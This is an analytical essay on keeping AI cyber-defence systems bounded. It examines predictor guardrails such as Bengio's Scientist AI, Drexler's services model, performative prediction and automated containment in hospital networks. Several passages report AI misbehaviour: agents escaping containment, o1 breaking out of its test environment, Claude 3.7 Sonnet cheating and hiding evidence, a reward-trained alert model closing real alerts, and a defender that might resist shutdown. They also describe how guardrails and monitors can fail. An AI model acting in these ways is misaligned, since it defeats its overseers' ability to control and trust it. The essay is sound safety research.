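In July 2026, during test runs by the UK's AI Security Institute, the maintainer of an open-source project rejected malicious code. Anyone can propose changes to such a project, and a maintainer decides which ones to accept. The maintainer was a person judging with context, but could have rejected the code without recognizing an attack. A maintainer can turn down a change because it is unnecessary or poorly explained, or because a stranger won't answer questions about it. Code stays out unless somebody accepts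 it, so the rejection is partly a success for Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of refusing by default.

Maintainers can also be deceived. An attacker using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years making useful contributions to XZ Utils, a widely used data compression program, and became one of its maintainers. In early 2024 he added a backdoor that gave access to computers using the program. No security tool flagged it. Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, was testing a database when he noticed that logins were using too much processing power and taking about half a second longer than usual. He kept investigating until he traced the problem to the backdoor.

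Of these cases, this is probably the clearest example of someone using broad understanding to catch an attack that narrow defences had missed. Freund knew enough about databases, logins and compression software to trace the delay from one to the next. But the first clue was a simple anomaly, and nobody had told him to look for an attack. To repeat what he did, a security service would have to start an open-ended investigation over a half-second delay, even though nearly all such delays turn out to be harmless.

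## Can a system with a general world model remain a bounded service?

According to premise 5 of the objection, a machine with knowledge like Freund's, extended to people and institutions, becomes an agent. In his Future of Humanity Institute report, Drexler distinguishes two ways to restrict an AI system. Developers can limit what it knows, or they can train it for a single task without limiting its knowledge. His counterexample to premise 5 is a system restricted in the second way, to translation.

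When Drexler wrote, Google had already gone some way in this direction by training one network to translate 12 pairs of languages. It had no more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) than a network for a single pair, and its translations were reasonably close in quality. Sentences with the same meaning produced similar patterns inside the network regardless of language, so it had learned something about meaning in general, although it still only translated.

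The training examples, the scoring and the limits on computing kept the translation network to its task, without anyone having to define translation formally. This is encouraging for defence, since nobody can write a complete definition of an attack either. Drexler expects many other tasks, from driving a car to engineering a city's transport, to follow the same pattern, though he leaves open how many. He also warns that the same understanding could create enormous risks if autonomous corporations used it to maximise profit without constraint.

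### How a defender differs from a translator

A translator has all the text it needs to translate before it starts. In the weekend upload, the deciding facts were not in the trace, so a defender with a fixed input would never have received them. The defender's builders could add contracts and change tickets to the input, but they would be guessing which records will matter in the next attack.

An attacker chooses his actions with the defender in mind, while few authors write to make a translator fail. But even translation becomes less bounded when someone tries to subvert it. For example, a language model asked to translate a document may follow an instruction hidden in the document instead of translating it.

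Machine translators also learn from millions of sentences that people have already translated, while the builders of a defender have no examples of the unanticipated attacks it must recognize. A defender's verdicts also change the inputs it receives later, because attackers learn from which uploads get through, whereas a translation rarely affects the next text to be translated.

Premise 5 is still false as a general claim, because translators have wide knowledge and a narrow task, and one such system is enough to refute it. But the differences between translation and defence weaken the inference from one to the other, because they concern whether a system confined to a narrow task can do a defender's job well.

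### Predicting what people would approve of

Drexler also proposes using broad knowledge to predict human approval. He quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that almost everything ever written is about people doing things and other people having opinions about it. A system could learn from news, fiction, court records and moral philosophy which actions people accept, and volunteers could improve it by trying to fool it with hard cases. It would need no desire for approval, since its output is only a prediction. If it predicted that people would be concerned but couldn't predict whether they would object, it could refer the case to a person.

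A model of approval suits the AI agent that deletes old files to save money. If somebody accurately describes the deletion as the loss of the only copies of contracts still in force, the model should predict that the company would object, even if nobody wrote a rule about contracts in advance.

An approval model is less useful when the defender doesn't know what is happening. The model could predict that people condemn theft and don't mind backups, but not which of the two is happening. Drexler concedes that predicting whether people would approve of an event is different from predicting the event, so these models may miss unforeseen and unintended consequences even if they judge intended ones well. Most people would see nothing wrong with starting all of a water company's pumps at once, because they don't know how that would affect the substation. Something else has to predict the power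 cut before the approval model can reject it.

Disagreement among people is a further limit. Drexler thinks the criteria for approval may be fairly simple for self-driving cars but intractable for tasks that broadly affect human affairs. A defender can avoid some of this difficulty because almost everyone disapproves of some attacks, such as cutting a hospital's power.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) proposes a predictor, the "Scientist AI", that could supply the missing forecasts. Its world model generates theories that would explain the available data, and its inference machine uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Because the system keeps several theories, its answers can reflect uncertainty about which one is right. If two equally plausible theories give a 10% and a 90% chance that a substation will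 fail, the system answers 50%, and the spread between the two estimates shows that the uncertainty comes from disagreement between the theories.

To use the system as a guardrail, an operator connects it to an AI agent. The guardrail blocks any action whose estimated probability of harm is above a threshold people chose.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) later explained how the design would learn from human writing without taking it at face value. Most text records that somebody said something, so the training data would keep "the provider said that a contract exists" separate from "a contract exists". The first is an observation, which could be explained by the second or by the provider's dishonesty. A defender judging the weekend upload needs this distinction, because a change ticket is evidence only that somebody filled in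 a form.

A component called the Explainer generates intermediate statements that bear on a question, such as "the pumps and the hospital share a substation". The Predictor estimates how likely each statement is and averages over them. This is much like the search for missing links between specialist fields.

The 2026 guardrail also compares the risk of giving an answer with the risk of withholding it. It measures the difference in log-odds, where the odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p). Suppose the chance of harm is 3% if the system answers and 1% if it withholds the answer. The odds are about 0.031 and 0.010, so answering roughly triples them, and the excess log-odds is ln 3.06, or about 1.1. An increase from one in a million to three in a million gives nearly the same excess. The operator sets the largest excess to tolerate, and the system returns no prediction if the excess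 is above that limit.

### The most cautious plausible theory

Averaging over theories can hide a danger that only one of them predicts. In their 2024 paper on a Bayesian oracle, Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, although nobody knows which. If that person is in the minority, the committee's average may look reassuring, so the researchers propose relying on the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible.

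Each theory gives probabilities for future observations and for harm. The system starts with a prior probability for each theory and updates it by Bayes' rule. It then ranks the theories from most to least probable, and keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Let w be the prior probability of the true theory. If α < δw, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds at every moment and for every action considered:

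true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory that remains.

For the weekend upload, suppose the system has reached these estimates:

| Theory | Probability of theory | Probability of harm if the upload continues |
|---|---|---|
| Migration to a new provider | 90% | 1% |
| Theft for sale to a competitor | 8% | 95% |
| Copying in order to plant altered files later | 2% | 90% |

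The average probability of harm is about 10%, so a guardrail with a threshold of 20% would let the upload continue. With α at 0.05, the cautious method keeps the first two theories and drops the third, because 2% is less than a twentieth of the total. The highest remaining estimate is 95%, so the guardrail blocks the upload.

But an α of 0.05 is too high to guarantee the bound. If the true theory started with a probability of 10% and the operator wants the bound to hold with 95% confidence, α must be below 0.005, which is low enough to include the third theory again. If the true theory started at one in a million, α must be below one in 20 million, and almost any theory that predicts disaster will count. The operator doesn't know w and has to guess it. To be safe against very surprising attacks, the guardrail has to block a lot of harmless activity.

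Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler bound for data that arrive independently from an unchanging source. After enough observations, the true risk never exceeds the estimate from the theory with the highest product of plausibility and predicted harm. They don't specify how many observations are enough, and attackers change their behaviour, which violates the assumption of an unchanging source. The first bound allows for change, provided the true theory describes how the attackers change.

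They tested both methods in a small game. A player chooses repeatedly among ten options whose rewards depend on a hidden pattern of ten bits, so there are at most 1,024 theories. The game ends after 25 choices, or earlier if a reward above a certain size causes an explosion. Over 10,000 games, a guardrail with a very small α prevented most explosions by rejecting nearly every choice, so the player earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected few choices and explosions were frequent. Values in between did about as well as simple averaging, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse.

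Even a guardrail that knew the hidden pattern allowed many explosions when it tolerated a 10% risk per choice. Over 25 choices that each carry a 10% risk, the chance of at least one explosion is 93%. Likewise, if a defender judges a million events a day and each event it allows carries an independent one-in-a-million risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in a day is about 63%.

### When every theory is wrong

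Both bounds require the true theory to be among those the system considers. Bengio and colleagues note that if it isn't, then under the simpler assumptions the system's belief will concentrate on the theories whose predicted observations are closest to the truth. They prove no bound on harm for that case.

Closeness in this sense can be very misleading. Suppose failed logins occur on 10% of days. One theory predicts 12% and no danger, and another predicts 30% and an attack in preparation. After 100 typical days, the data favour the first theory by roughly 90,000 to 1, although neither theory is true. The data test only what the theories predict about logins. If a real attack is under way by a route that neither theory includes, more data of this kind will raise the probability the guardrail assigns to there being no attack.

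Plan recognition has a similar weakness because it always assigns zero probability to a goal missing from its list. But a theory of how the world works can cover far more than a list of goals or attacks. A theory that includes pumps, electrical loads and the hospital's connection to the grid can predict the power cut even if nobody has thought of using pumps as a weapon. A theory of processors that included caches and wrong guesses could, in principle, have predicted Spectre. An attack can therefore be unanticipated and still fall within the theories. The guardrail fails when the attack depends on a mechanism that no theory contains, or when the guardrail's search never reaches the theory that does.

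The second failure may be common in practice, because a full theory of the world would be too large to compute with. Bengio and colleagues suggest using partial explanations instead, like the stories people tell about what could go wrong before a risky decision. Nobody has proved that a bound still holds with partial explanations, and much would depend on which ones the system generates.

The records of harm may also be false. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when the logs record harm. While the logs are accurate, both theories make the same predictions, so no observation can distinguish them. If an intruder deletes the evidence, the second theory will fit the data better, because the system learns from the logs. The cautious method at least keeps both theories until the first deletion, provided α is small enough. If the first theory counts tampering with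 the logs as harm, the guardrail can try to block even the first attempt.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

The Bayesian guardrail is part of a wider programme that David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024 under the name Guaranteed Safe AI. As Bengio and colleagues summarise it, the programme has three components. A world model describes how the world behaves, and can be a probability distribution over theories. A safety specification defines which states are unacceptable. A verifier checks whether an action or policy would violate the specification. The guarantee can be probabilistic.

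The seL4 proofs have the same structure on a small scale:

| | seL4 | A guardrail for a hospital's power |
|---|---|---|
| **World model** | A model of the processor and the kernel's code | Theories about the grid, the water system and the staff |
| **Specification** | What the kernel may do | The hospital always has power |
| **Verifier** | Software that checks each step of a proof | An upper bound on the probability of a power cut |

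The seL4 team could write down its world model and list what it left out. A model of the grid, the water system and the staff would have to come largely from machine learning, and nobody could list everything it omitted. The verifier might work perfectly and still approve an attack that the model doesn't represent. Spectre exploited that kind of gap in a much smaller model.

Worden thinks that learned world models can't support a guarantee. He imagines a program that multiplies numbers by looking up the answers in a huge table of unknown origin. If it passes 120 tests, a user knows only that it works in those 120 cases and has no reason to trust it in the next one. People trust a pocket calculator because they have a simple theory of how it works, which testing can confirm. He argues that a neural network is like the table, so engineers should build the guardrail's world model with symbolic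 AI or conventional software. That would make the model easier to inspect, but he also wants it to cover social and mental life, and it is hard to see how anybody could write all that by hand. Comparing a neural network to the table is also too strong, because a network often gives right answers in cases that resemble its training data, which a table of unconnected facts would not, though that resemblance is most likely to fail in an unanticipated attack.

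### What LawZero has built

Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, in June 2025 to develop the Scientist AI. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, its immediate goal is a tool that developers could attach to existing models as a guardrail. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* describes that system as still being built.

Most of what LawZero has published is theory. Its research page lists a position paper, a non-technical overview and one experiment on existing language models, but no test of a guardrail. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components of the Scientist AI at scale. Bengio and colleagues list requirements for the process that would separate claims from facts in the training data, but they don't provide a finished algorithm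 for it.

The best experimental evidence for the guardrail is a game with ten options. This doesn't count against the idea of a predictor without goals, but it leaves open whether one could match the attackers it would face. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quotes Bengio as saying that the guardrail must be "at least as smart as the AI agent" it monitors.

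### Predictions that change what they predict

A predictor that only answers questions can still influence the world. Suppose a bank's customers trust the predictor's forecasts. If it publishes a probability of failure below 50%, they leave their money in place and the bank fails with probability 10%. If it publishes a probability of 50% or more, they withdraw their money and the bank fails with probability 99%. A published forecast of either 10% or 99% would therefore be correct. Juan Perdomo and colleagues named such effects performative prediction in 2020.

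The predictor becomes dangerous if a developer trains it to be accurate about what happens after it publishes. Its average squared error would be 0.09 with the forecast of 10% and about 0.01 with the forecast of 99%, since near-certain events are easier to predict. Training would therefore favour the forecast that ruins the bank, and the system would be steering events although its only task was prediction.

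In the 2025 version of the design, Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the system what would happen in a counterfactual world where it doesn't exist or has no effect on anything else. In the bank's case, it would forecast the chance of failure if nobody read the forecast. This suits many of a defender's questions, because the defender usually wants to know what will happen if nobody intervenes. It is less helpful for predicting how an intruder will respond to being cut off, because that response depends on the defender's action.

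In the 2026 design, the Predictor instead treats each possible published answer as an outside intervention and forecasts its effects, so it would report that publishing 10% leads to a 10% risk and publishing 99% leads to a 99% risk. Separate software then chooses among the answers that are consistent with their own effects, using rules that people can inspect. If there are none, it can pick one that comes close. Training never rewards the Predictor for what happened after publication, so it doesn't push the Predictor to favour the bank's failure. But whoever writes the rules still has to decide which outcome to bring about.

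Drexler had considered a related problem with advice. Suppose one plan is worth 100 to a client if she follows it, but there is only a 50% chance that she will, while another is worth 80 and has a 90% chance of being followed. A system that maximises results will offer the second plan, because its expected value is 72 rather than 50, and it will also gain by making any plan sound better than it is. If developers instead score each plan on the assumption that the client follows it, the system will offer the first plan and gain nothing from persuasion. Drexler warns that competition may undo this, because customers may prefer the adviser whose advice is most appealing.

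### Goals acquired in training

Developers can also give a system goals without meaning to. Bengio recalls in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that AI agents escaped their containment in 2026 and coordinated toward goals nobody had specified, including cyberattacks. He and his collaborators suspect that two features of current training are responsible. Models that learn to imitate human writing may also learn to imitate human drives, such as self-preservation. Further training then rewards answers for their effect on the people who evaluate them, which can teach a model to please or deceive them.

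Separating claims from facts is meant to deal with the first of these. For the second, Bengio and colleagues require training to be "consequence-invariant", meaning that the score depends on a fixed body of data and a prior, and never on what happened because somebody used an answer. This excludes the trial-and-error training that produced the simulated network defenders. It also prevents a security company from keeping whichever version of its defender proved most accurate after deployment. The company can only add what it learned to the data for a later training run.

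Even so, training might produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. The safety case groups all possible Predictors by how well they score, and bounds the probability of a dangerous one by

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R,

where R is the largest proportion of dangerous Predictors at any score before training, and C is the most by which training can increase that proportion. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The inequality itself is simple. The safety case depends on the reasons for thinking that R and C are small.

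The argument for a small R is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. If a plot required the guardrail to underestimate the risk in 20 answers, and each error independently had a one in ten chance, the chance of all 20 would be one in 10²⁰. The argument for a small C is that training contains no signal that would favor those errors. Both arguments are plausible for a plot that the Predictor would have to carry out alone. But errors in neural networks often have a common cause, so one mistaken belief about forged contracts could produce all 20 errors without any plot.

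An attacker can also do the coordinating by trying many methods, finding one whose danger the guardrail underestimates, and using it repeatedly. Bengio and colleagues exclude adversarial queries from their safety case, along with honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. They also leave open whether the data contain enough information to recognize the relevant hazards. Their argument therefore bears directly on premise 5 but provides little evidence about whether the Predictor would recognize an attack.

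Hidden goals remain possible too. The Explainer must state its reasons in words, and the Predictor checks whether they support the conclusion, so a deceptive explanation should usually score badly. However, Bengio and colleagues accept that a network could hold beliefs that it cannot express in words. In the experiment on LawZero's research page, researchers disturbed the internal activity of language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters while the models read a text, and the models could often identify which sentence had been affected. Some training methods cause similar disturbances, so a model might be able to detect when it is being trained, and a model with hidden goals could use that information to behave well only during training.

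The bound also assumes that training begins with an unstructured collection of possible Predictors, in which dangerous ones are very rare. TRT World reports that LawZero will use open-source AI models to train its system. If a guardrail began as one of those models, it would inherit any drives that model had picked up from human writing, and the argument for a small R would need revision.

### One model in many roles

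Drexler wrote his report just before large language models changed how developers build AI. Many readers took it to mean that engineers would train a separate system for each task. That now looks wasteful, because developers can spend heavily on one general model and then adapt it cheaply to each task.

Drexler replied in 2023 that general capabilities can support focused roles. The same model can act as a translator for one client and a medical adviser for another, with extra training or instructions to keep it to each task. But he conceded that language models made general agents easier to build than he had expected, and that a model able to imitate many kinds of people could also imitate a dangerous agent.

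Giving a service a general world model changes what keeps it bounded. Training a system only to translate removes whatever doesn't help with translation. A general model instructed to translate keeps its other abilities, so its operators have to limit it from outside. They can erase its memory after each task, give it no tools and accept only a short answer in a fixed format. These limits can be quite strict. For example, a guardrail that can return only a probability has few ways to act on the world, however general its world model is. But an operator can remove these limits in minutes, whereas a system trained only to translate would need new training before it could do much else.

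Reliance on a few general models also weakens another of Drexler's safeguards. In his Future of Humanity Institute report, he recommends checking powerful systems against one another, using diverse critics with different histories and conflicting objectives, so that any one of them can expose a deception. He notes that similarity, including a shared history, makes collusion easier. Two critics adapted from the same model share most of their history. If each misses 10% of attacks, both will miss only 1% if their errors are independent, but the full 10% if they inherited the same blind spots, even without colluding. Using models from different companies should help, although those models learn from much of the same text.

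### From world model to agent

The theorems about what capable agents must know show that such agents contain world models. They don't show that anything with a world model is an agent, so they don't support premise 5. A table listing the probabilities of each action's outcomes is a world model, but it doesn't choose an action. An engineer trying to keep the hospital's lights on could use the same table as a saboteur trying to put them out.

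But turning the table into an agent may take very little work. A short program could query a predictor for the outcome of every available plan and then carry out the plan with the best result. With five possible actions at each step and plans of ten steps, there are about 9.8 million plans, which an ordinary computer could check if each answer took a fraction of a millisecond. The program would have a goal, look ahead and act. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees do not stop anyone from using the Predictor this way. Premise 5 is therefore false of a predictor that only answers questions, but a defence built around one may still be an agent, depending on what its operators connect to the predictor.

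## Does acting on its judgments turn the defender into an agent?

After a predictor estimates that the weekend upload is probably a theft, somebody still has to decide which records to check, cut the connection, and stop the intruder from disabling the defence. People may be too slow to do all of this, and if software does it, the defence gains some agency. How much agency it gains depends on which jobs the software does and how tightly its operators limit each one.

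### Choosing what to inspect

A defender learns more from the same number of checks if it can use each result to choose the next check. Suppose an intruder altered a database at some point in the past 1,000 days, and every daily backup since then contains the change. Checking ten backups at even intervals narrows the date to a span of about 90 days. If the defender instead starts with the middle backup and keeps halving the range of possible dates, it finds the exact day in ten checks.

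In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern cites gains like these as a reason to expect systems that choose their own data to outperform those that don't. But the backup search is a few lines of code, and it stops when it finds the date. Choosing what to inspect adds little agency if people have chosen the question and the records to search, but much more if the defender also decides which questions are worth asking, as Freund did when he noticed that logins were slow.

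*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) measured the effect of this freedom in a simulated company network. Simple detectors raised alerts, and a language model decided which ones analysts should see. In one version, the model received a prepared file of evidence with each alert, while in the other it could look up the recent activity and background of any person, device or program.

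| Model | Attacks still visible to analysts, prepared evidence | False alarms a day | Attacks still visible, own investigation | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 30% | 2.7 | 47% | 18.7 |
| Gemini 4 | 37% | 3.3 | 41% | 9.3 |

Both models dismissed fewer real attacks when they investigated, but their false alarms multiplied. The test had only 73 attacks, so the gain for Gemini 4 amounts to about three attacks. This is weak support for Gwern's view, because investigating may simply have made the models less likely to dismiss any alert.

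Operators can limit an investigator by giving it read-only access, a fixed set of queries and a budget for each case. But some enquiries are also actions. A phone call to the storage provider could warn the thief if he has an accomplice there, so enquiries outside the company may need a person's approval.

### Remembering earlier cases

Attackers can spread their work over days or years, and a defender that forgets everything after each alert will miss the connection. Canale's detectors keep a risk score r for each person, device and program. When a suspicious signal of weight w arrives, the score changes to

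1 − (1 − r)(1 − w).

Two signals of weight 0.5 in quick succession raise the score from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.75, above the alert level of 0.7. The score halves every six hours. If the intruder waits a day between steps, the score has fallen to about 0.03 when the second signal arrives, and that signal raises it to only about 0.52.

A longer memory would catch this intruder, but harmless oddities would also accumulate in it. When Canale lengthened the memory's half-life from one hour to 24, false alarms rose from 9.7 to 120 a day. Limiting memory therefore reduces false alarms as well as making the defender less like an agent.

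A numerical score contains no plans, but a defender becomes more of an agent when its memory carries its own intentions from one case to the next, such as a decision to keep watching a certain employee. To avoid this, operators can keep the facts in an archive that people can read and correct, and start each investigation with a fresh copy of the model. The archive could cover an attacker like Jia Tan, who prepared for more than two years, without any AI system pursuing a goal for that long. But each fresh copy would still need a reason to look that far back.

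### Acting before anyone can approve

Canale also simulated the response to those 73 attacks. Under one policy, a person reviewed every alert, with delays drawn from an assumed pattern of working hours. Under the other, the system isolated anything the model classified as malicious with at least 80% confidence, closed alerts the model classified as benign, and sent the rest to a person.

| | A person reviews every alert | Automatic containment |
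|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to contain | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Human reviews a day | 76 | 6 |

The automatic system took 16 actions a day, two of them against harmless activity, such as an engineer dealing with an incident. Raising the required confidence to 95% reduced the total to 14 a day, 1.3 of them against harmless activity.

Automation contained fewer attacks mainly because the model classified some of them as benign and closed their alerts, so nobody looked at them. Letting the model close alerts did more harm here than letting it isolate machines. An operator could probably keep much of the speed of automation by letting the model isolate machines but not close alerts, although people would then have many more alerts to review.

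Companies already let security software act without asking for approval. According to Microsoft, the automatic attack disruption feature in its Defender products can block a device's communications, suspend an account, or restrict what a suspicious account can do on protected machines. A newer feature, still in preview, temporarily cuts most of a device's network traffic. Staff can undo all of these actions. Microsoft recommends handling threats automatically and advises customers to exempt only a limited number of devices.

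Microsoft reports at least 99% precision for these containment actions, which would mean that at most one in a hundred hits something harmless. The figure is the company's own, and it doesn't measure how many attacks the system misses. Before engineers let a new detector act, they run it in an audit mode to check its quality. Their decision therefore depends on its record on past attacks. No such record can exist for an unanticipated attack, so either people respond at human speed or the defender acts on a judgment that nobody has been able to test.

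Recent research prototypes decide whether an action needs human approval by how much damage it could do. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) allows reversible containment once a second AI component, the Critic Agent, has checked it, but requires a human decision for irreversible changes to the network. Its alert stage took a median of 2.31 seconds, 36.7% of the whole response, which implies a total of about six seconds. *AgentSOC* (2026) ranks possible responses by their effect on the business and asks a person to approve high-risk ones. Its language model answered in 480 milliseconds on average, so if a person took even a minute to approve an action, approval would account for nearly all the delay.

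### Protecting the defender itself

A competent intruder will try to disable the defender early, perhaps with an administrator's stolen password. A defender that obeys every shutdown command from a valid account is useless against this. But a defender that can judge which shutdown commands to obey could also resist its legitimate owners. Staying in existence is one of Bostrom's convergent subgoals, and the builders would have a good reason to give the defender that goal deliberately.

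Builders can avoid this by having something else protect the defender. A small separate program could check every few seconds that the defender is running and restart it from a clean copy if it isn't. Shutting the defender down could require two people with physical keys, so that one stolen password would not be enough. The defender then needs no information about shutdown and no way to prevent it. It does not have to survive every attack, as long as the restart program keeps running.

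Engineers already build in some protection for a defender's access to the machines it guards. When Microsoft's software isolates a device, it keeps the device connected to the required security services so that staff can investigate. The software's designers wrote this exception, so it keeps its access without having to plan for it. A fixed exception is easier to inspect than a general instruction to remain effective, but attackers can study it too.

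### Why tools might turn into agents

These limits all have drawbacks, and several writers argue that people will remove the limits because of them. Gwern uses Amdahl's law, which states that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the remaining parts come to dominate. If human approval takes up half the time of a decision, improving the software can at most double the overall speed. He also expects people who approve a system's proposals all day to lose the skill needed to check them, so that their approval becomes a formality.

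Gwern's more ambitious argument, about intelligence, is that the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to do nothing except answer questions. He adds the condition that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. AlphaGo, the program that defeated the world's best Go players, reached professional strength by learning to predict human moves, then went well beyond it by playing against itself. But AlphaGo could lose millions of games without doing any harm, whereas a defender can't experiment by disconnecting real hospitals. It could instead practise in simulations of the kind Drexler proposes for his design competition.

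In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong considers a system that only recommends plans. Someone asks it for the best way to reach a goal with the resources available, which include the system itself. Because the system may be more capable than anything else its owner has, the best plan for almost any goal might be to turn the system into an agent that pursues it. The plan could do this as a side effect, without stating it openly.

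One commenter on the post objected that a tool told to complete a finite task and then stop would simply stop. The reply was that a tool that stops after suggesting a plan could still suggest any plan. The plans themselves can be restricted by letting a service recommend only items from a list, such as "block this connection for 30 minutes", so that it can't recommend giving itself control of the network. That works for familiar responses, but an unanticipated attack may need one that isn't on the list. Armstrong's conclusion also doesn't depend on a cunning machine, since Microsoft's staff already recommend automatic action to customers because it works faster.

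In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI systems become more driven and more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. They cite two examples of behavior that developers had not asked for. OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to repair a faulty test, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes cheated on programming tasks and, according to users, hid the evidence.

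Canale observed a milder version of this in a small language model that reviews alerts. The training gave these rewards:

| | The alert is a real attack | The alert is false |
|---|---|---|
| **The model closes it** | −1 | 1 |
| **The model sends it to a person** | 0.5 | 0 |

If an alert has probability p of being a real attack, the average reward is 1 − 2p for closing it and 0.5p for sending it to a person. Closing has the higher average reward whenever p is below 0.4, so a model that maximized its average reward would close an alert with a 39% chance of being real. Before reinforcement learning, the model wrongly closed 36% of alerts about types of attack missing from its training. After reinforcement learning, it wrongly closed between 43% and 86% of them in six runs. More training on labelled examples, without these rewards, reduced the figure to 13%.

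Canale considers the incentive a plausible but unproven explanation. The model showed no sign of pursuing a goal of its own. But the result supports part of Yudkowsky and Soares's concern, because training for a reasonable-looking score made the defender take more decisions away from people, especially with unfamiliar attacks.

The last argument is about what the attacker can do. According to a published summary of Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, well-behaved AI systems would often fail to stop hostile ones, because attack may be easier than defence, people may not trust the defenders, and resources may be short. The summary lists few remaining options, including a friendly but "non-corrigible" defender, one that people could not correct or shut down. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that a defender that follows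 its operators' wishes has to stay within the law, because the operators are liable for what it does, while a hostile AI has no such restriction.

If these writers are right about the balance between attack and defence, limiting the defender could mean losing. Drexler's plan instead depends on defenders having far more resources than attackers. A defender with a big enough lead has time to ask permission before acting. This disagreement about the lead probably matters more to the result than any argument about whether tools naturally become agents.

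### Fast tactics and slow strategy

Drexler accepts that people will hand some decisions to machines because machines are faster, such as those in missile defence and financial trading. He calls these decisions tactical and contrasts them with strategic ones, where more is at stake, there is more time, and it may be unclear what counts as success. An AI system that could make an excellent strategic decision could also offer an excellent set of options, so people can benefit from its abilities and still make the decision themselves.

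A strategy developed slowly can still provide for fast action. American planners spent decades revising a nuclear strategy that provides for a very fast counterstrike. A hospital's managers could likewise spend months deciding what its defender may disconnect, for how long and in what circumstances, and then let software carry out the policy in seconds. If something unexpected happened, a manager could quickly choose from a short list of options. Drexler thinks that surprises that require a large change of strategy at superhuman speed will be rare, especially if people have had superintelligent advice.

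The rarity of surprises that the standing policy doesn't cover is less reassuring when an attacker has good reason to create them. Many small tactical actions can also add up to a strategic one. If 500 hospitals use the same defender and a false alarm makes it disconnect a server in each of them, the disconnections together cause a national emergency, even though none of them exceeds the defender's authority. A cap on the number of simultaneous automatic actions would prevent this, but it would also let a real attack on all 500 hospitals move faster than the defender could respond.

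Another reply to Gwern is that nearly all of a system's intelligence can sit in a predictor that has no agency, so the part that acts can be small and easy to inspect. Developers of language models have typically used most of their computing power to train a model to predict text from a fixed collection, and much less to turn it into an assistant or agent. Developers now use more reinforcement learning, so the proportions have probably shifted. A bigger difficulty is that a small part can supply all the agency, as with the short program that queries a predictor about every available plan and carries out the best one. Inspecting that part is still worthwhile because it determines the whole system's goal.

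### Isolating a hospital server

Suppose a server that holds a hospital's drug charts starts contacting dozens of other machines and rewriting files. It may have ransomware, which encrypts data so that criminals can demand payment, or a technician may be installing an urgent upgrade. If the defender isolates the server, nurses must use paper charts, and some patients get their medicine late. If the defender waits for a person to decide and the attack is real, the ransomware spreads.

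*Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (2026) would require an AI defender to justify such a choice by its effects on data security, availability and the organisation's work, and to predict what would happen if it did nothing. A simple calculation brings these together. Let p be the probability of an attack, C the harm of isolating the server unnecessarily, and D the extra damage an attack would do before a person reviewed the case. If staff would isolate the server anyway after confirming an attack, isolating it at once is better when pD is greater than (1 − p)C, or

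p > C / (C + D).

Suppose C is 10 units of harm, and an attack does 3 units of damage for every minute of waiting. A partial block, which stops the server from contacting other machines but lets the wards read their charts, might prevent 80% of that damage and do only 2 units of harm.

| Situation | C | D | Act at once if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person can review in 30 minutes | 10 | 90 | 10% |
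| A person can review in 5 minutes | 10 | 15 | 40% |
| 30 minutes, during a medical emergency | 200 | 90 | 69% |
| 30 minutes, with a partial block | 2 | 72 | 3% |

The same evidence can justify isolation on a quiet night and rule it out during an emergency. A detector that reads only network logs can estimate p but not C, so it needs information from a person or service about what is happening on the wards. An on-call expert reduces the need for automatic isolation, because if review takes five minutes, isolating automatically prevents only the damage that would occur in that time. A milder response helps even more, because at a threshold of 3% the defender can act on weak suspicion and let a person decide whether there is an attack.

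The rule that machines may take reversible actions and people must approve irreversible ones doesn't settle this case, because staff can reconnect the server in a minute but can't undo the delay to a patient's dose. According to trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview*, Microsoft's automatic device isolation works only on end-user workstations, so it wouldn't isolate this server. For critical machines, Microsoft describes more specific blocks that stop an attack from spreading while avoiding lost productivity, similar to the partial block in the table.

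Managers could turn the table into a standing policy. The defender might apply the partial block by itself for half an hour, while full isolation would need a senior clinician's agreement. If nobody answered within five minutes and p was very high, the defender could isolate the server anyway. This is the division of labour that Drexler recommends, and it gives the software very little freedom. The policy's weak point is its reliance on p. If the attack is of a kind new to the detector, the detector may report a probability of 0.1%, and the defender will then do nothing, however well the managers have chosen the other numbers.

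### Dividing the powers of defence

Operators can split these jobs among separate services. One service reads the logs and estimates probabilities. Another investigates with read-only access. A third proposes a response from a list, and a fourth can only block a listed connection for up to half an hour. No service can change its own permissions or another's. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a commercial system from IBM that assigns investigation, threat hunting, identity management and vulnerability analysis to separate agents.

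The advantage is that the limit on damage doesn't depend on any service being trustworthy or correct. An intruder who takes over the investigator can send false evidence to the other services, but can at most cause a half-hour block on a listed connection. The intruder could request the block again when it expires, so renewals need a limit too.

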